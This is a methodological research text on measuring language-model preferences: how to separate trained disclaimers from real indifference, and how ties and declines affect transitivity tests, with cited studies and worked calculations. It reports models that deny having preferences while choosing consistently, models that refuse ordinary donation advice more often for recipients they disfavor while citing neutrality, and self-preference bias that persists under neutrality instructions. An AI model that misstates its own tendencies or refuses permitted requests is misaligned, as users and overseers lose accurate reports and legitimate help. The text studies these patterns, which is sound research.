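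Rewards offer another way to vary the difference. A tie should give way to a very small reward, while a real preference should survive some cost. Tagliabue and Dung let three Claude models move between four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on subjects the model had said it was interested in, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in the room that matched its stated interests:

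| Model | No coins | That room costs most to enter | That room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

With four rooms, a model with no favorite would read about 25% of its letters in each. Sonnet 3.7 behaved roughly like an indifferent agent in two ways. It was close to that figure without coins, and when entry earned coins, it moved to the room that paid the most, the one with criticism. But it did not avoid the most expensive room when entry cost coins, and nobody had told the models what coins were for. The models also earned coins for entering a room rather than for reading in it, so some sessions turned into coin collecting, and Sonnet 3.7 ended the reward sessions with an average of 1,150 coins. A better version would reward the task itself and tell the model what the reward is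 worth.

This test is most informative when the model keeps declining. If it chooses, it may have treated the question as one about quality, with a right answer, and a model trained to deny preferences can still answer that kind of question. If it keeps declining, the researcher should check its answers to plain factual questions to rule out option capture.

### Change who is asked, or for whom

The third test keeps the two tasks and changes the people in the question:

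- "Which of these tasks do you prefer?"
- "Do one of these tasks. You choose which."
- "Which of these tasks should another assistant do?"
- "Which of these tasks should my colleague do?"

The second version is the most useful because it still leaves the choice to the model but doesn't mention preferences. If the model disclaims preferences in the first version but consistently picks one task in the second, the wording caused the disclaimer. If it declines to choose within the same pairs in both versions, it is more likely to be undecided about them.

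A model asked to choose a task for someone else may recommend one because it suits that person, so a definite answer shows only that the model can rank the tasks. The researcher should check whether this ranking agrees with the model's choices when it must choose for itself.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared the preferences models state with the advice they give. They asked five unnamed frontier models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. In separate conversations, they asked which of the two a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had a correlation between 0.94 and 0.98 in every model.

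The models also refused many of the requests for advice. If these refusals were blanket, they would be equally common for every recipient. To test this, Slama and colleagues repeated each request until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

The models' stated reasons for refusing sometimes revealed less about their preferences than how often they refused. One model's refusal rate depended on its preferences, but it cited neutrality in 87% to 94% of its refusals, whether it ranked the recipients high or low. In three other models, the reasons also varied with preference. These models called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their most favored recipients, but in only 51% to 61% of those involving their least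 favored.

A refusal that sounds the same every time can still contain information about preferences, and a researcher who saves only the text of refusals will miss it. However, safety training could also explain the pattern, since less favored recipients may be more controversial and the training could make a model more cautious about them.

### Give permission in both directions

A researcher can tell the model that it is fine to have a preference or to have none. If training has taught the model to disclaim preferences, telling it that having one is fine may be enough to stop the disclaimers. But a model may also treat this permission as a request and make up a preference.

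To reduce refusals, Slama and colleagues added the sentence "I understand that this is a subjective decision" to their request for advice. They acknowledge that this wording may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences.

Short additions to a prompt can have large effects. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. They then added a sentence or two, unrelated to the task's content, before the task. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings, and warning that effort would make no difference lowered them. When a model had to choose between two tasks, it strongly avoided one with this warning.

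Pairs of identical tasks can show whether a model is complying with the hint, since there is nothing to prefer. Here are two invented models, with the share of pairs on which each declines:

| Model | Different tasks, no hint | Different tasks, permission to prefer | Identical tasks, no hint | Identical tasks, permission to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80% | 25% | 95% | 93% |
| T | 80% | 25% | 95% | 30% |

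Permission to choose has the same effect on both models when the tasks differ. Model S still declines when the tasks are identical, so it now chooses only when they differ. Model T picks a favorite even between two copies of one task, which means it is following the hint that it should choose. As a second check, the choices a model makes with permission should match its forced choices on the same pairs.

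Testing the opposite permission, that having no preference is fine, requires pairs with an obvious favorite. If a model starts declining to choose between those options when given this permission, it is again following the hint.

An instruction to be neutral can also leave a model's choices almost unchanged. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), system prompts told models which AI system they were, sometimes falsely, and told them to be neutral or unbiased. The instruction did very little to reduce the models' bias in their own favor. A model that has learned to sound neutral may likewise keep making the same choices.

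### A worked example

Suppose a model declines to choose on 80 of 100 pairs of tasks, usually with a disclaimer. The researcher removes the neutral option and collects 20 answers for each of those 80 pairs, using five wordings and both orders as described above. On 60 pairs, the model picks the same task at least 18 times. On the other 20 pairs, it picks each task between 6 and 14 times, which counts here as showing no lean.

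If the model were picking at random, the probability of 18 or more answers for the same task would be

2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

for each pair. Among 80 pairs, chance would produce about 0.03 such results, and the researcher found 60.

This calculation treats the 20 answers as independent, but a quirk in one wording could affect all four answers to it. In the worst case, each wording would fully determine its four answers. A tied pair would then come out the same way under all five wordings one time in 16, or on about 5 of the 80 pairs, which is still far below 60.

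So in 60 of the 80 pairs where the model declined to choose, it consistently tended to pick one of the tasks when it had to. If its disclaimer was a claim about how it chooses, it was false for those pairs. The 80% neutrality rate also greatly overstates how undecided the model is, since only 20 of the 100 pairs could still be ties or gaps.

Those 20 pairs need more testing. A fair coin would land heads between 6 and 14 times in 20 flips about 96% of the time, so the results fit a tie. But a model that chose one task 65% of the time would land in that range about three times in four, so some of the 20 pairs may reflect weak preferences. The researcher should also check the answer letters, since a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 10. Improving one task in each pair can then separate ties from disclaimers.

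The model's forced choices on the declined pairs can be compared with its forced choices on the 20 pairs where it chose freely. If they are less consistent on the declined pairs, declining partly tracks weaker preferences. If they are equally consistent, something other than preference strength made the model decline, such as a topic that resembles an opinion question.

### Whether forcing creates the preference

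The forced choice may have created the apparent preference. A model that doesn't really prefer either of two tasks may follow a fixed rule, such as picking the one that sounds more useful, and so pass the first test easily. Mahajan and colleagues raise a similar worry about forced comparisons.

Collecting more forced answers can't answer the objection, because it would only measure the rule more precisely. Better evidence would come from situations where nobody asked the model to choose between the two tasks.

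Nahum and colleagues had five models rate each task on its own and, in separate sessions, choose between pairs of tasks and carry out the one they picked. The larger the gap between two ratings, the more often a model chose the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher on average. When it switched between the two tasks, their ratings did not differ significantly for any of the five models, as we would expect if switching reflects real indifference.

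The model rated each task alone, so a forced comparison can't have created the ratings. However, the model was also required to give a rating, and a high one may mean that it expects to do the task well rather than that it favors the task. With only two repetitions, a model that picks at random will repeat its choice half the time, so the consistent choices must include some ties.

Free writing constrains a model less than a forced choice does. Wang and colleagues first let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to derive 20 "leisure" questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these to all nine types of question from Quora, often by hundreds of Elo points. The models' free writing therefore predicted their choices between two options. Part of the effect may come from style, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and models favor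 well-written ones.

Both results are evidence against the idea that forced choices come from the forcing alone. But they concern general tendencies, so they don't show whether the choice on any single pair reflects a preference. For the invented model, the researcher would need separate ratings or free behavior that match its choices on those 60 pairs.

### See whether the choice affects later behavior

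The fifth test requires more than consistent answers. If a preference matters to the model outside the questionnaire, it should affect something else the model does.

Zhou and Ackerman tested this in June 2026 with seven models. They first had each model make forced choices between outcomes, such as saving 60 giraffes or saving two people, and fitted a utility model to the answers. The utility model predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. The fitted rankings were also sensible, since saving more members of the same group almost always ranked higher.

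They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese, and framed the tasks as a competition. They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For one text, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other, from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

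| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first text |
|---|---|
| Favored outcome against disfavored outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. A flaw in the method is unlikely to explain this, given the other rows. A plain instruction to try harder improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so what the sponsor would fund could affect the text. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays helped.

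Slama and colleagues found something similar in February 2026. Their models gave advice that closely matched their preferences, but those preferences did not consistently affect how well the models performed tasks. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two of the five models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. In one of these, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least favored to 89.5% for the most favored. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed none. On longer tasks, in which models used tools to do research or solve cybersecurity puzzles, preferences made no significant difference, though that part of the study was too small to rule out small effects.

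The advice result is weaker evidence of real preferences than its correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Performance is a stricter test of preference, and the results there are mostly negative.

Zhou and Ackerman's results appear to conflict with those of Nahum and colleagues, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks and found that models did better on those they had rated higher, with correlations of about 0.33 to 0.41. However, the type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings, and a model may both rate coding tasks highly and be good at them. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what depended on it, which tests more cleanly whether a preference motivates anything.

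They conclude that a consistent ranking is not evidence that the ranked outcomes work as incentives. A model that says it has no preferences would therefore be wrong about its forced choices, but it could still be right that its behavior doesn't depend on getting the option it picks.

The negative results don't settle whether the models have preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may make models do their best whatever is at stake, which would hide the effect of a preference. People also have preferences that don't change how hard they work. For example, someone who reliably chooses tea over coffee may not write a better essay when the reward is tea.

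The researcher could use this design with the invented model. The model would do the same short writing task many times, and the prompt would promise one of the two tasks from a pair as its next assignment if the text was good enough. An instruction to try harder would serve as the control. If the instruction affects the quality of the text but the promised task doesn't, the 60 preferences so far describe only how the model answers questions.

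### Models that refuse to take part

These tests matter most for models trained to disclaim preferences, but those models are also the most likely to be dropped from a study because they refuse to answer. When Tagliabue and Dung tested their welfare questionnaire, most of the open and commercial models they considered refused too often to be usable, and most of the commercial ones refused up to 80% to 100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. They kept four models that either had no such training or expressed uncertainty instead of refusing: three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 70B.

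Leaving out the models that refused was a practical decision, but it biases the sample toward models that answer questions about themselves. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models, 16 refuse, and in 3 of the remaining 4 the model's statements match its behavior. The study would report agreement in 75% of its models. Among all 20, the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, depending on the 16 that refused.

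Tagliabue and Dung, like Šekrst, don't accept trained denials or trained claims as evidence. They also warn that models trained to express uncertainty may tend to answer near the middle of a scale, so even the models that took part may look more neutral than they are.

If a model refuses a questionnaire, researchers can still run tests that don't require it to describe itself. A model that won't rate its own sense of purpose may still choose between two tasks when asked to do one of them, and the quality of its writing may still vary with the consequences.

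### What research on model internals adds

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying only on its answers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept, such as bread, in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. An open model from Google reported noticing something about 11% of the time. When the researchers weakened its trained tendency to refuse, that rate rose to 64%, and false alarms rose from 0% to about 7%. Training can therefore suppress accurate reports about what is happening inside a model.

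The experiment doesn't show that a model's denials of preference also hide real preferences. The researchers could check every report because they knew which concept they had planted, but nobody has planted a preference in a model that denies having any. Noticing a disturbance is also a different ability from reporting a lasting tendency to choose, and the researchers warn that their setting is highly artificial and the results may not carry over to other kinds of self-report.

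Removing denials doesn't guarantee accurate reports. Before post-training, the Google model claimed to notice a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted. In a second open model, the preference optimization stage of training first made the answers informative by nearly eliminating false alarms. So training that teaches a model to say "no" can make some of its answers more accurate.

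### From results to readings

The table covers pairs where the model declined to choose when it had a neutral option. "Reworded" means the researcher gave the model permission to have a preference or left out the word "prefer".

| Forced choice | One option much better | Reworded | Later behavior | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same item throughout | Still declines | Chooses, matching the forced choices | Differs between the options | Trained disclaimer over a preference that affects behavior |
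| Same item throughout | Still declines | Chooses, matching the forced choices | No difference, though an instruction to try harder works | Trained disclaimer over a ranking that has so far appeared only in answers |
| No lean | Picks it, even after a small improvement | Still declines | No difference | Tie |
| No lean | Picks it, but only after a large improvement | Still declines | No difference | Gap, if the model noticed the small improvement |
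| No lean | Still declines | Chooses, but inconsistently | No difference | Trained disclaimer with no preference found beneath it |
| Any result | Still declines, and also declines on plain facts | Any result | Any result | Option capture |
| Changes with order or wording | Any result | Any result | No difference | Cannot tell, because the prompt may be deciding the answers |
| Same item throughout | Picks it | Chooses, even between identical tasks | Not tested | Cannot tell, because the model may be following hints |
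| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Not tested | Cannot tell |

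## Counting ties and declines when testing transitivity

After sorting a model's neutral answers, a researcher can check whether its preferences are transitive. If the model must choose one item from each pair, three items give three choices, and the only possible violation is a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. A model that can also answer "equal" can be inconsistent in more ways, and "transitive" can mean several different things.

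### Four rules for three items

Write x ≻ y when the model prefers x to y, and x ~ y when it rates them equal. A study could test any of these rules:

- No strict cycle: x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x never occur together.
- Transitive strict preference: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Calling x and z equal breaks this rule but not the first one.
- Transitive indifference: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.
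- The mixed rule: if x ≻ y and y ~ z, then x ≻ z. Likewise, if x ~ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.

Each of the three pairs can come out in three ways, which makes 27 patterns. The table counts the patterns that break each rule:

| Ties among the three pairs | Patterns | Strict cycle | Breaks strict preference | Breaks indifference | Breaks mixed rule | Breaks any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
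| One | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 14 |

A study that looks only for strict cycles can therefore find violations in 2 of the 27 patterns. Testing all four rules of full transitivity would find violations in 14.

### Ties, gaps and declines

Researchers should treat a decline as missing data because, unlike a tie, it leaves the model's ranking of the options unknown. Merging ties and declines can create false transitivity violations and hide real ones.

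Suppose a model has a perfect ranking of 16 tasks, with no ties, but declines to answer on a random 20% of the pairs. If the researcher counts those declines as ties, about 22% of the triples will break full transitivity. In a typical case, the model prefers x to y and y to z but declines to compare x with z, and the scoring program records x ~ z. If the researcher leaves the declines out, there are no violations.

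The opposite mistake is to treat ties as missing data. If a model answers x ~ y, y ~ z and x ≻ z, dropping the ties removes the triple and hides the inconsistency, so the test can detect only strict cycles.

Gaps need a third treatment, because incomparability doesn't have to be transitive. In the small-improvement test, a gap produces two incomparable pairs and one definite preference. That pattern is consistent, but it would count as a violation if the researcher coded the gaps as ties. Only the first two rules apply to gaps. A model that prefers x to y and y to z should still prefer x to z, so answering "not comparable" for x and z is a violation.

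"It depends" and "I cannot tell" are best treated as missing until a follow-up question settles them. Mahajan and colleagues excluded both "equal" and "depends" because widespread ties would have spoiled the rankings they wanted to correlate. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the remaining answers could only be used to look for strict cycles.

### What random answers score

Suppose a model answers at random. It calls each pair a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either item with equal probability. The chance that a triple forms a strict cycle is (1 − t)³/4, and the chance that it breaks full transitivity is

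(1 − t)³/4 + 3t(1 − t)²/2 + 3t²(1 − t)

The three terms cover triples with no ties, one tie and two ties.

| Tie rate | Strict cycles | Breaks strict preference | Breaks full transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forced choice) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1/3 | 7.4% | 29.6% | 51.9% |
| 1/2 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| 9/10 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 25.7% |

When a third of pairs are ties, adding the neutral option cuts the random model's strict cycles by more than two thirds and doubles its violations of full transitivity, even though its answers are equally meaningless with and without the option. If a real model's cycle rate drops from 10% to 3% when it can answer "equal", it may not have improved, because random answers would also give 3% if half the pairs were ties.

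Each study therefore needs its own random baseline. A simple way to get one is to shuffle the model's recorded outcomes among the pairs, reverse each definite choice with probability one half, and recompute the violation rates. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of rates expected by chance at that model's tie rate.

Another option is to count only the triples with a definite choice on all three pairs, and report the share of them that are strict cycles. The share expected from random answers is then 25% at any tie rate. But few such triples may be left.

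### How much data is left

With 16 items there are 120 pairs and 560 triples. If half the pairs are undecided at random, about 70 triples remain fully decided, and if 80% are undecided, only four or five do. Each pair belongs to 14 triples, so a single odd answer can create several violations, and a margin of error that treats the triples as independent will be too small.

The remaining triples are also likely to be the easy ones. In the random utility model described earlier, a model chooses x over y with probability s(d). With three items whose utilities are evenly spaced, it produces a cycle 25% of the time if neighboring items have equal utilities, 12.7% if they differ by 1, and 2.8% if they differ by 2. A model that takes the neutral option on close pairs will therefore show fewer cycles in its remaining answers, even if its preferences haven't changed.

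The researcher can use the answers from the forced-choice baseline to compute the cycle rate for only the triples that the model fully decided when it had a neutral option. If that rate is as low as the rate with the neutral option, the neutral option merely removed the harder triples.

### Coherent values can give intransitive ties

Breaking the indifference rule does not prove that a model's values are incoherent. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described agents that notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold. In his example, a person tastes a long row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Neighboring cups taste the same, but the first and last taste different.

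Suppose three tasks have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the model detects only differences larger than 1. It will rate the first and second as equal, and the second and third as equal, but prefer the third to the first.

This can happen often. If 16 tasks are spaced 0.3 apart, a model with the same threshold will tie on 42 of the 120 pairs, or 35%. Of the 560 triples, 68 (12%) will break full transitivity, even though the model has exact values and makes no random errors. Random answers with the same tie rate would break it in 53% of triples. All 68 violations have two ties, and none breaks the strict preference rule. Answers on three items can break full transitivity in 14 patterns. A threshold can explain the six with two ties but none of the other eight, so a study should count the two groups separately.

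A threshold can also look like incomparability. In the example above, the tasks worth 0 and 1.2 could be the original and improved versions of one task. The model rates both as equal to the task worth 0.6 but prefers the improved version to the original. The Small Improvement Argument takes this pattern as a sign of a gap. A second improvement can separate the two explanations. If a model with a threshold of 1 prefers each version to the one before it, the twice-improved task must be worth at least 2, so the model should also prefer it to the task worth 0.6. If there is a real gap, the model may still rate those two tasks as equal.

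### Fitting ties with a model

Two standard models extend the random utility model to ties. In both, d is the utility of x minus that of y.

Rao and Kupper (1967) add a threshold η, which is zero or more:

P(x ≻ y) = s(d − η)  and  P(y ≻ x) = s(−d − η)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead gives the tie its own weight ν:

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

The probability of choosing x has e^(d/2) on top of the same fraction, and that of choosing y has e^(−d/2). With η = 0.69 and ν = 1, both models give a tie one third of the time when the items are equally good, but they differ as the gap grows:

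| Utility gap | Rao and Kupper: x / tie / y | Davidson: x / tie / y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 2 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 67% / 24% / 9% |
| 4 | 96% / 3% / 1% | 87% / 12% / 2% |

In Davidson's model, adding a tie option reduces both items' shares of the answers by the same proportion. At a gap of 2, the odds of x over y are 7.4 to 1, the same as in a forced choice. In Rao and Kupper's model they rise to 12.4 to 1, because the tie option takes a larger proportion of the weaker item's answers. A researcher who has forced answers for the same pairs can check which model fits, but has to compare them pair by pair, because pooled answers also become more one-sided when the close pairs drop out.

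Neither model has a term for declines, so the researcher should fit either one only to choices and ties. If ties stay common even when the gap is large, option capture is a likely cause.

### Cycle rates when models must choose

Most evidence on transitivity comes from forced choices. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. But the events ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and cycles are rare among items that differ so much. In the calculation above, a gap of 3 between neighboring items already lowers the rate to 0.4%. A set of similarly attractive tasks would be a harder test.

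Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used closer options. They took five sets of gambles from experiments on human transitivity. One pair, for example, offers a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 or an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. Ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 compared the gambles in six number formats. Because the answers varied, the researchers tested two definitions of transitivity that work with probabilities:

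- Single ranking: the model has one ranking, and on every pair the higher item wins at least half the time.
- Mixture: the model draws a ranking at random for each answer, and every ranking it draws is transitive. On three items this requires P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1, whichever item is called x, y or z.

A set of answers can pass either test and fail the other. If x always beats y and y always beats z, but x beats z only half the time, the answers fit a single ranking but not a mixture of rankings. If x beats y with probability 0.6, y beats z with probability 0.6, and x beats z with probability 0.4, the answers fit a mixture but not a single ranking.

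Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence of a violation. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which have had post-training, and seven of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The tests are strict, in that only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities over five gambles fit a single ranking and only 5% fit a mixture. However, a model that tosses a coin on every question passes both tests, because all its probabilities are 0.5. So does a model that always picks the first gamble, once the researcher combines the two orders, as Song and colleagues did. The absence of substantial evidence of violations in the base models could therefore mean that they have no preferences.

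The study also kept the models from declining. One base model had produced replies including "I choose neither" and "I can't choose", so the researchers accepted only a single token after the words "I choose Gamble".

In a newer study, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the probability of each answer directly, which made it possible to test each order separately. GPT-5.2 and four other models judged which of two moral violations was worse. There were six groups of seven violations, and with five models and two orders this gave 60 sets of choices:

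| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Single ranking, higher item wins at least 50% of the time | 36 |
| Single ranking, higher item wins at least 90% of the time | 8, six of them from GPT-5.2 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only a partial and unstable structure. The first result looks better than that when compared with random answers. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns over seven items are transitive, so random answers would probably not have passed in any of 60 sets.

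The instability is a more serious problem. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. Position bias can create a perfect ranking. If a study always lists the items in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first option will seem to rank them in that sequence, and in reverse after the swap. On one group of violations, swapping the options almost completely reversed Grok's ranking. Passing a transitivity test in one order is therefore weak evidence of a preference.

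Averaging can also make a ranking appear. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. If all of a model's separate sets pass the mixture test, their average must pass too, but averaging can also turn failures into a pass. On the single-ranking test, averaging can turn failures into a pass or passes into a failure. Suppose the probabilities of x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

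Ties played almost no part in this study. When instructed to respond with only a number, Gemini sometimes assigned probability to "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

### Judge models and ties

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and many of these judges may declare a tie. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models compare answers to 805 instructions and averaged the results over both orders. They then scored the same judgments in two ways. In one, any average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. In the other, there was no such band. The ranges in the table cover four groups of three competing models:

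| Judge | Triples with a violation, no tie band | Triples with a violation, tie band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.2–2.9% | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.2–2.0% | 20.9–22.9% |

The same GPT-3.5-Turbo answers look almost perfectly transitive without the band, but their rate of intransitivity is more than ten times higher with it. Position affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of the instructions, so averaging the two orders left many results close to 50%. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, and Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases like this one explain the model's low rate without the band.

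The paper lists 14 patterns that violate transitivity. That is the right number, but two of the printed patterns are transitive, apparently because of a misprint, so anyone who reuses the paper's scoring rule should check it first.

Xu and colleagues also compared one judge with and without an explicit tie option. GPT-4-Turbo judged three models of similar quality and reasoned before each answer, sometimes with a checklist of points to consider. These are the numbers of violations among the 805 instructions:

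| Prompt | Scoring | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No tie band | 47 | 92 |
| Reasoning | Tie band | 153 | 144 |
| Reasoning and checklist | No tie band | 52 | 139 |
| Reasoning and checklist | Tie band | 177 | 193 |

The option to declare a tie increased transitivity violations in three of the four comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge declares a tie instead of looking for subtle differences. But extra ties also raise the number of violations expected from random answers. The changes were much smaller when the scoring already counted near-even results as ties, which fits the second explanation. Working out how much of the increase this explanation accounts for would require the tie rate in each condition.

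In this comparison, a model judged other models' writing. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a model's own preferences are more transitive with a neutral option than without one. The answers that Mahajan and colleagues have published could be used to run one, since their models compared the same 16 values with and without that option.

People seem to choose more consistently when they are allowed to put off choosing. In experiments with real goods published by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in 2022, participants who could defer a choice at a small cost were generally more consistent in the choices they did make than participants who had to choose.

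### Contradictions among ties

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that most of the transitivity violations in their judge models came from ties rather than cycles. The judges could declare a tie, but under the standard method the researchers also recorded one whenever reversing the order of a pair changed the result. A tie produced by this order effect could then contradict the judgments on other pairs.

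The main results in *TrustJudge* are also easy to misread because they give the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. When Llama 3.1 70B judged qualities such as factual accuracy and coherence, 18% of triples contained a violation, but 45% of sets of four did. The random baseline also rises with set size. For sets of four, it is 62.5% with forced answers and 89.7% with ties on a third of the pairs.

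The proposed remedy adds up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and records the most likely result. For Llama 3.1 70B, this lowered the share of sets of five with a violation from 15.2% to 4.4%. Part of the improvement is probably real, because the old rule ignored how strongly the judge leaned in each order. But the remedy also turns many ties into choices, which leaves fewer chances for a contradiction. That is sensible for ranking answers, but in a study of neutral answers it would remove some of the ties that the researcher wants to measure.

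### Several rankings in one model

A model can produce cycles even if each of its answers follows a consistent ranking. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often: x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785, and Chawla and colleagues use it to explain language models' conflicting answers.

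Seven models compared 50 items in each of four domains: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than checking for cycles. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A model that picks x over y 80% of the time, y over z 70% and x over z 60% fails this test, even though it clearly ranks x first, y second and z third. A high failure rate on this test is therefore not comparable with a cycle rate.

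Violations also appeared on questions with correct answers, where they can hardly reflect competing values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver as the third-largest city, and the most heavily weighted ranking placed it 41st. It is actually 19th. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% failed the strict test, compared with 5.7% overall. Confusion about one item may likewise cause a cycle among preferences.

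Allowing several rankings often improved predictions of held-out choices, mostly for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed depended on both the model and the subject. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that only 13 of 60 sets of choices fitted a mixture of rankings. One possible reason is that Chawla and colleagues pooled each model's answers over four wordings and both orders before fitting the rankings, which makes a mixture easier to fit. Some of the rankings may apply only to particular wordings or orders. Fitting the mixture separately for each wording and order would test this.

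Neutral answers could also help test whether a model is undecided because its rankings conflict or because the items are nearly equal. It should take the neutral option most often on pairs where the rankings disagree strongly in the first case, and on pairs that every ranking places close together in the second. The existing data can't be used for this test, because the models had to pick one item. Chawla and colleagues also removed the "neither is funnier" answers from the human judgments of jokes that they used for comparison.

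### What to report

A study that tests transitivity with a neutral option should report, for each model:

- how many pairs ended as choices, ties, gaps and declines
- how it turned repeated answers and both orders into one outcome per pair, including the width of any tie band, and whether a different rule changes the result
- violations of each of the four rules per triple, with two-tie violations counted separately because a threshold can explain them
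- the random baseline for each figure, computed with the same scoring and at the model's own tie rate
- the number of fully decided triples, and the share of them that are cycles
- the cycle rate of the forced answers on those same triples
- the results for each order and wording before any averaging
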